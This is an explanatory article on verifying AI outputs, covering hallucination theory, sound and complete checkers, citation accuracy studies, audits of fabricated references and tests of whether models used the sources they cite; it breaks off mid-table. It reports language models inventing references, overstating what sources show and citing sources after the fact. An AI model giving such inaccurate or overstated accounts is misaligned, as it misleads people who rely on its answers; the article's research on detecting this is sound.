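# Verifiable AI: evidence, confidence estimates and proofs for model outputs, and their limits

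## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifiable AI refers to techniques that attach something checkable to an AI system's output: a source, a probability of being right, the result of a check by another program, a mathematical proof, or a record of which model ran. The need is clearest for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they produce true and false sentences in the same fluent style. The term has no agreed definition, and some of the confusion about it comes from its history.

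### Origin of the term

The older meaning comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science in which engineers specify mathematically what a system must do and then prove that it does so. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cited seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in this way, as a precedent for AI. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) gave the name "Verified AI" to the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. In their scheme, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the property holds. It usually produces a counterexample if the property fails, and some tools supply a proof if it holds. Much of the paper is about how hard the inputs are to write. For example,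 it is hard to define mathematically what a car's camera module must do to tell humans from other objects, so they suggested specifying the whole car's behavior instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from everything around it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applies the word "verifiable" to claims made by companies that build AI, such as a promise to follow stated rules on the use of data. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The paper notes that this sense is looser than the one in formal methods, since most such claims will never be established with certainty.

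Other groups use the same vocabulary for different problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "verification" to mean demonstrating to one actor that another is complying with agreed rules. *Understanding Verifiable AI*, a page by the vendor Chainlink, defines verifiable AI by cryptographic proofs that a model executed correctly. Such proofs don't establish that the model's answer is right. Someone with a particular answer from a model has a narrower question than any of these, namely which parts of the answer they can check and what a successful check would establish.

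### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

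Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) builds on the fact that any model that predicts text can also generate it, although predicting text well and generating it well are different aims. A good predictor gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, whether or not that text is true.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. All three answers had the requested format, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from a correct one. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

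The same paper proves that errors of this kind arise even when every sentence in the training data is true. The proof turns generation into a sorting test. Take a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities: anything above a set threshold counts as valid. Let *m* be the share of statements that this test sorts wrongly. Then the model's rate of false output satisfies

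error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which ordinary pretraining (the first stage of training, on a large body of text) tends to make small. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the middle term hardly matters. Birthdays follow no pattern. If the training data do not contain a date, no amount of cleverness about language recovers it, *m* approaches one half, and the bound approaches certain error. A related result gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

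This theorem applies to models fresh from pretraining and does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Nachum's team point out that a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a very limited product. They think hallucination persists after later training partly because of how models are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess always scored at least as well.

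In retrieval, software fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, so the probabilities of the next tokens depend on the documents as well as the question. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucination, but they say search is not a panacea. A model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and documents don't help with errors in reasoning, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in all ten trials. Retrieval also gives the reader a source outside the model to open and read, which is arguably its greater benefit for verification.

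### Claims, evidence and checkers

Suppose a town council asks a model whether to strengthen a footbridge. The model replies that the corroded deck can safely carry 180 kilonewtons, citing an inspection report. It calculates that a dense crowd would exceed this limit, because 5 kilonewtons per square metre on a deck 20 metres long and 2 metres wide comes to 200 kilonewtons. It supplies a short program that schedules closures for the work, avoiding market days and days when the neighbouring crossing is shut. It recommends strengthening the bridge this year and gives its confidence as 80%.

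A claim is one statement in an output that a person or program can check separately, such as the figure of 180 kilonewtons. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use an argument to connect the evidence to the claim, and they call a claim asserted without justification an assumption. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this framework. Of the three elements, the argument is the most likely to be missing from AI output. For example, a link appears next to a sentence, and the reader has to work out how the source bears on it.

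So the council has to check three things about the 180-kilonewton figure, because confirming one does not establish the next. It needs to know whether the inspection report exists, whether the report supports the figure or gives a number from before the corrosion, and whether the figure is true, since inspectors also make mistakes.

A specification is a precise statement of correct behaviour, written so that a machine can check it. For example, "no closure falls on a market day" could become a specification, but "the closures are convenient" would first need a definition of "convenient". A checker is a program or a second model that accepts or rejects an output. It is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies it. Both properties matter, because a checker that rejects every output is sound but useless.

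Some checkers ask random questions, so their soundness and completeness are expressed as error rates. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines soundness error as the chance of accepting a false claim, even when the party offering the proof chooses its strategy to deceive, and completeness error as the chance of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. For one group of six mathematical task families, the paper proves soundness errors below 2⁻²³, roughly one in eight million. More rounds of questioning lower the soundness error. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), if a false claim passes one round with probability *q*, it passes *T* rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ. At *q* = ½, the chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million. This bound holds only if the rounds are independent, and extra rounds help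 little if the questioner misses the same errors each time.

### Four strengths of assurance

A guarantee is a statement about outputs that must hold if its listed assumptions hold. Proofs provide the strongest kind, because they cover every case within the assumptions, including those an adversary picks. They still depend heavily on those assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave), a safety specification and a verifier, and any resulting guarantee holds relative to the world model. If the world model for a footbridge leaves out wind, a proof that the bridge is safe applies only in still air.

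Statistical guarantees apply to a rate over many cases. A procedure might guarantee that at least 90% of its answers will be correct, provided that new questions resemble those used to set it up in a mathematically precise sense, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Readers therefore need to know whether a guarantee limits false acceptance against every possible strategy or only an average error over some distribution of tasks, a question that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises about earlier work. A single system can combine the two. The paper describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 design in which a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer. Soundness, the limit on false acceptance, must hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is an average over inputs.

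A measured track record, such as 900 correct answers to 1,000 test questions, ranks below these. For most uses of language models, it is the best evidence available, but it becomes a guarantee about future answers only when someone can state and defend why new questions will resemble the old ones. *Trust but Verify* illustrates the risk that they won't. It used language models as verifiers and compared the accuracy of the answers they accepted with the accuracy of those they rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, that gap collapsed and the verdicts fell to near chance, which the paper attributes to the verifiers' lack of the necessary knowledge.

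A bare assertion is a claim with no evidence beyond the output itself. Examples are "I have double-checked this" when no log of the check exists, and a confidence percentage from a model whose percentages nobody has compared with outcomes. The percentage is easy to overrate because it looks like a measurement.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

Checking an output is worthwhile because it often takes less work than producing it. A consultant's blog post, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), gives the standard example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Mathematical proofs can also be hard to discover, but once a proof is written formally, software called a proof assistant can check each step mechanically. Similarly, finding the right sentence in a long inspection report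 may take an afternoon, but confirming that a quotation appears on page 41 takes a minute.

In each case the producer also supplies the factors, the proof or the page number, which makes the check short. The checker doesn't need to know how the producer found it or to trust the producer. The post therefore concludes that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable when verifying it is far easier than generating it, but this holds only if somebody runs the check.

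Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* describes how the work of checking an answer compares with the work of producing it across different tasks. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose but years to test. Forecasts are even harder to check in one respect, because there is no outcome to check against before the event, and a single outcome afterwards is very weak evidence of whether "80%" was the right probability.

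In a summary of a hundred papers, omissions are harder to detect than false statements. A reader can check each sentence against the paper it cites with modest effort. But if the summary leaves out the three papers that disagree, every sentence in it can still be true, and the reader may have to read all hundred to discover the omission. Showing that any output has no flaws is similarly difficult, because it requires checking every place where a flaw could be, rather than finding a single example.

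Preparation can make outputs easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that test cases with ample coverage do the same for some programming problems. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so the effort is much more worthwhile when many answers will be checked the same way than for a council with one bridge.

### Evidence for the footbridge answer

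An AI model can cite a source for a figure, such as an inspection report stating that a deck holds 180 kilonewtons. A reader can easily check that the report exists and contains the number, especially with a page reference. Reading the report more carefully cannot establish that the deck holds that load, because that depends on the inspector's work.

A calculator can confirm that 20 × 2 × 5 = 200, which is close to a proof of the load calculation. But it can't confirm the inputs. If the deck is really 2.4 metres wide rather than 2, the load is 240 kilonewtons, even though the multiplication was correct.

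The council could seek a proof that the scheduling program respects the rules for every possible calendar, or it could run the program once and check the 365 days in the schedule it produces. Checking that one schedule is far easier and is probably all the council needs. Neither method will catch a rule that nobody wrote down, such as keeping the bridge open for the school sports day.

The remaining part to check is the recommendation, where "80% sure" could mean two things. If it means that an independent engineer would find the capacity below 200 kilonewtons, the claim is falsifiable, and the 80% could be compared with how often the model's 80% statements on comparable questions have proved correct, which is a test of calibration. If it means that strengthening is the right decision, the answer also depends on the budget, the town's other needs and how much risk the council will accept.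 No specification covers those, so no checker can accept or reject the result. The council could ask a structural engineer to review the whole reply, which is a good check but may cost nearly as much as asking the engineer in the first place.

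## Citations: whether the source exists and supports the claim

A citation's value as evidence depends partly on how the system produced it. The inspection report behind the council's figure of 180 kilonewtons could have got into the answer in four ways, each of which rules out different mistakes.

### How systems produce citations

A model can write a reference from memory, as it writes any other text, and an invented reference looks just like a genuine one. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tallied six early studies and found that 51% of their 732 references were fabricated. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, and found that 35 of 176 references (20%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for reviews of major depressive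 disorder, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This pattern fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models make errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data.

GPT-4o also supplied DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles, for 33 of the fabricated references. Twenty-one of these DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so anyone who checked only whether the link worked would have accepted those references.

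A model that uses retrieval can tag each sentence with a marker for one of the fetched pages. If the software accepts only markers that match a fetched page, the cited source must exist. A model that types out the web address itself can make a small error that produces a dead link. Neither design stops the model from citing a page that doesn't contain the claim.

A system can also write first and search for sources afterwards. The search returns real pages, so invented references should be rare, but the sentence can't have come from the page it cites. A system that looks for pages agreeing with its sentences will also sometimes find support for a false one.

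The strictest citations point to exact characters in a document the user supplied. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Citations API as an example. If ordinary software copies the quotation from those positions, the document can't be invented and the quotation can't be misworded. The quotation can still mislead out of context. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) took word-for-word snippets from two open-source research systems and used a model to judge whether the full document supported each one. About 4% of snippets failed in one system and 6% in the other because the extraction had dropped necessary context. An exact pointer also doesn't show that the model's sentence depended on the passage, which only experiments on the model can test.

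### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two fractions. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose the council's answer makes four statements that need a source. It cites the inspection report for the deck's capacity, and the report supports the figure. It cites the report and the council's minutes for the date of the inspection, and both give that date. It cites a news story for the cost of repairs, but the story doesn't include it. It cites nothing for the age of the bridge. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

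The system could improve either number without helping the reader. If it deleted the citation to the news story, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. If it attached every source to every sentence, recall would rise or stay the same, but precision would probably fall sharply.

The example's 50% and 75% match the averages that Nelson Liu and colleagues found in an early study of AI search, according to Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023). Crowd workers judged the answers that four search engines, including Bing Chat and perplexity.ai, gave to 1,450 queries. The statements that seemed most fluent and useful tended to have the weakest support. Since then, the systems have changed more than the measures. A deep research agent now searches over many steps, reads or skims dozens of pages and writes a long report. Few readers will open all of its links.

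### Invented links and dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) automated the simplest check, which is whether a cited web address leads anywhere. Their program requested each link and recorded those that failed to connect or returned an error, except for one error code that sites often send to block automated visitors.

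A link to a page that has disappeared can return the same error as a link to a page that never existed. To tell them apart, the program looked up every failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. It counted a link as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none.

Across ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, this test classed 3.0% to 13.3% of links as hallucinated. Overall, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed, but the archive held copies of about two thirds of those pages, which suggests that the agent had found real pages through an out-of-date index. None of the failed links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, although the samples were small, at roughly 300 to 400 links per model.

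The two deep research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight simpler models. Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had the highest rate of all, 13.3%. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the simpler models' average, so the combined rate is not good evidence that deep research itself produces more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, but they could not confirm this from outside.

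They also describe their rates as a lower bound, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page that the archive never saved and that has since gone offline counts as invented, which raises the rate. The models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

Models can fix most of their broken links with a simple tool. Rao's team wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while they answered 435 questions. The models could test their links, replace the bad ones and test again. The share of links that failed to resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

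Those figures slightly understate the share of bad links. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When the team opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were bad. If the same share applied to Claude's unclassified links, they would add about two percentage points to its 0.8%. Two of the paper's numbers also conflict. It classes 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers as likely hallucinations but reports that only 0.6% failed to resolve.

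The method also works only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the checker and then proposed the same bad links again, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Even when a model uses the checker well, the checker tests only whether a link works. The model could still replace a dead link with a live page on the wrong subject, much as GPT-4o's invented references had working DOIs.

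### Why two audits of published papers disagree

Invented references also reach the scientific literature, and two large audits in 2026 produced very different totals. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported in *The Lancet* that 4,046 were fabricated. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone.

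Zhao's team covered the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, as well as PubMed Central, the archive of published biomedical papers that Topaz's team also used. The wider scope explains little of the gap. For August 2025, Zhao's team estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central and 4,598 on the three preprint servers combined, so almost two thirds of the total came from the archive that both teams examined.

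The two results for that archive still differ when converted to the same scale. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao's estimate for August 2025 is 0.27% of references. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

Most of this probably comes from what each team could see. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the Lancet audit worked. The program fetched the PubMed or Crossref record for a reference's identifier and compared it with the reference's text. References that didn't match went through filters meant to remove false alarms. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

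But an article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter this audit only if it carried another article's identifier or a made-up one. The audit left out the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier, where one would expect to find most invented references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the audit as accepting DOIs as well, whereas press reports mention only PubMed identifiers, but an invented article would have no DOI of its own either. The system's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it called fabricated really were. The team did not estimate how many it missed, as Practical Neurology noted in *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

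Zhao and colleagues searched for references by title, so they could check those without an identifier. They searched two large databases, used a model to exclude items that weren't academic references and clean up badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Some genuine references still fail to match because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the team took the unmatched share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as the background rate and counted only the rise above it as hallucination. They used a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers and assumed that the trend to August 2025 would continue until December.

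The figure of 146,932 is an estimated excess, not a count of individually identified fake references. Anything other than fabrication that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. There is some evidence that AI is the main cause, since arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The method can also undercount, because it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference passes once enough authors have copied it.

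The Lancet count should be read as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rough estimate of scale that can't show whether any particular reference is fake. Neither establishes that a language model wrote a given fake, because paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) also invent references. The audits do all show that fabricated references have become more common. In the Lancet data, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

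Hallucinated references also appear in papers about language models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found at least one in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

Anyone who wants to say that a specific reference is hallucinated still has to check it by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Automatic tools don't yet replace manual checking. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong authors to non-existence. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. If ten of 1,000 references were bad, a tool with those error rates would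 catch nearly all of them but also flag around 500 good ones.

Fake references tend to stay in papers once they are published. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints with hallucinated references to their journal versions and found that 85% of those references remained. In the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Fake titles now also appear as entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. This is a worry for verification, since a database lookup can return a match for a paper that doesn't exist.

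### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC measured how often cited pages do support the claims. They had 14 models with web search write reports on 130 research questions. A parser split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citation, and other software fetched the cited pages. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged topic and support.

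For the 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic. The share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages therefore learns very little about whether those pages support the claims.

The team then varied the maximum number of tool calls two models could make. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a search engine.

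| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page on topic | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: page on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

The average fall between 2 and 150 calls is 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had already fallen by more than half that much by the tenth call, while Claude Opus 4.6 changed little after the fiftieth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, though a system that searches more may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. The results for each depth don't include the number of citations, so it is hard to tell how much of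 the change is noise.

The absolute levels warrant caution, partly because the judge is itself a model that makes errors, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The judge gave a sentence zero if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the verdict was uncertain. The paper calls the score "factual accuracy", but a true statement with the wrong link fails. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of the statements are false.

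The scores also depend on how much of each page the judge saw. For the topic test, the software cut pages to their first 5,000 characters, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no limit for the support test, but if the same cut applied, any fact further down a page would have counted as missing. The parser may also have lowered scores, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, perhaps including some that the source was never meant to cover.

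DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark that supplied some of the questions, is usually quoted as showing citation accuracy of about 78% to 94%. Those results are for older models, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a real decline. The rules for pairing sentences with sources and for scoring missing text could easily explain much of it. Until someone scores the same reports both ways, a support rate is hard to interpret without its scoring rules.

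Many deep research systems divide the work among agents, which are model instances with separate roles. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. To find where the mistakes come from, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, depending on the system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results for a query together made mistakes in 62%.

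The errors fell into four types. A sentence could have no basis in the agent's input (a hallucination), rely on input that had no citation, lack a citation of its own, or cite only some of the sources it needed. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors that reached the final report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the input contained the material but the citations were missing or incomplete. Readers can't tell the two apart, because both look like a claim that its link doesn't support, but developers need to fix them differently. Hirsch's team told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it raw snippets instead of the researchers' notes, which raised citation recall by only 5%. Their judge was also a model, and it matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample.

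### Conclusions that overstate their sources

Checking one sentence against one page works for reported facts, but readers often want a deep research report for its conclusions, which draw on many pages. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied a failure they call smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of them support at least part of it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

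One report in their study concluded that combining three techniques for reducing a model's computation would let developers keep very large models without a large increase in response time. The cited sources showed that each technique can save computation in some settings, but none included a test of all three together, and each technique adds some overhead. The conclusion could still pass a sentence-by-sentence check because each citation supports part of it.

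Their measure, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions and keeps the confidence and scope with which the report stated them.
2. For each conclusion, one agent goes through the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a second agent looks for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies the conclusion. Both record quotations.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that each document bears on, such as performance or cost, and merges duplicates across documents.
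4. The system files each quotation under the aspect it concerns, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together.
5. A judge model compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

The sorting matters because simply counting documents for and against would miss conflicting results within a single paper. One report favoured one way of generating images over another and cited a paper whose model had won in human ratings but lost on an automated test. A simple tally would count the paper as support, whereas SmoothScore puts both results under the same aspect.

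Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe smoothing. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the range across the four sets for OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both with web search, and for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

| System | Mean score | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
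|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Gemini wrote the longest reports, and its conclusions often presented a strong result as a universal one. Across all the systems, questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising tended to lead to smoothing. These questions imply that one approach is better, and the model drops qualifications to justify its choice.

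The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two people scored 73 of the claims with the judge's rubric. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them about as closely. But that person gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more. The share of materially smoothed claims could therefore be a good deal lower than the table shows, although disagreement of this size seems unlikely to put Gemini level with Sol. SmoothScore can also understate the problem, because it reads only the documents that a report cites and can't penalise a report for leaving out a study with contrary findings.

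Part of the cause is that the systems rarely read the pages they cite. GPT Luna 5.6, another OpenAI system in the study, opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Qualifications usually appear in the body of a paper, which both systems rarely opened.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone did much less. With the instructions but not the documents, Luna's share fell only to 26%, perhaps because a model can't report limits that aren't in the text it is given. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so they take longer to read and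 cost the company more to generate.

### What a correct citation leaves open

A source that exists, supports the sentence and is fairly represented may still be wrong. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 life-science reviews that had each cited paper-mill articles at least three times. One of them cited 13 articles that journals had since retracted. A January 2023 US federal rule on health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks cited another of the reviews. Each of those citations led to a real document, and a checker that compared the reviews with their sources could have passed them all.

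A source can also be out of date. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* examined fake articles that the journal had retracted. Other papers cited each one an average of 4.3 times before the retraction and 4.1 times after it. Researchers evidently miss retraction notices, and a model that works from a search snippet is even less likely to see one. The council's inspection report would also be out of date if the deck had corroded further since the inspection.

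Whether the cited sources are representative is harder to check, because it depends on pages the reader never sees. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The search engine behind each chatbot returned a limited number of results and strongly favoured particular websites, which differed between platforms. Some claims also rested on results that the answer didn't cite. Zhao and colleagues found a related bias in academic papers. In papers with hallucinated references, the genuine references favoured more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. Each of those genuine references could pass a check for existence and support while the list as a whole under-represented less prominent researchers.

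## Whether the model used the source it cites

A model can cite a page that supports its sentence without having used that page. Suppose the council's model was trained on an old news story that gave the deck's capacity as 180 kilonewtons. The model writes the figure from memory, then cites the inspection report because it gives the same number. A reader who opens the report finds the figure there, so the citation passes every check on support, even though the model didn't use the report to produce the answer.

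### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it. A source can be either one without being the other. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) gives an example of a source that causes a false statement without supporting it. A user asks how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) GPT-4o has. The model finds an article stating that the older GPT-4 has one trillion, and gives that figure for GPT-4o.

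*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then looking for a passage to cite.

Often it doesn't matter whether the model used the report it cites. If the council only wants to know how much the deck can carry, a report that supports the figure is good evidence however the model arrived at it. It does matter if the council has to show how the answer arose, perhaps because its rules require the decision to rest on the latest inspection. It also matters for predicting the model's errors on other questions. If the inspector revises a figure, a model that relies on the reports will give the new one, but a model that relies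 on memory may repeat the old one. A model that relies on memory will probably also do badly on a small bridge that no newspaper wrote about, even if its citations for the first bridge were perfect.

### The planting test

Readers can't tell from an answer's text whether the model used the sources it cites. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant material shouldn't change which source a model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. To test this, they had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the first answer hadn't cited.

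Those rates had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on smaller models. Each trial had three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from one sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
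3. The model answers again from the altered passages. The program finds the sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one trial, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised an episode of a Batman television series and mentioned neither the actor nor the film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still available.

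The control is a run without the planted words. Subtracting it gives the effect of the planting:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is always zero. Without the added words, the model gets the same passages as in the first run. Because it always chooses its most probable token, it also gives the same answer, which didn't cite the passage for that sentence.

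The control matters much more when the program plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan's baseline model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer in 100% of trials, because the program had chosen passages that the answer cited. With the planted words, it did so in 79% to 90% of trials, a rate that would suggest widespread post-rationalization if there were no control.

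Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. That training rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. The table gives the attributable rate in the main version of the test.

| Question set | Passages from | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
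|---|---|---|---|---|---|
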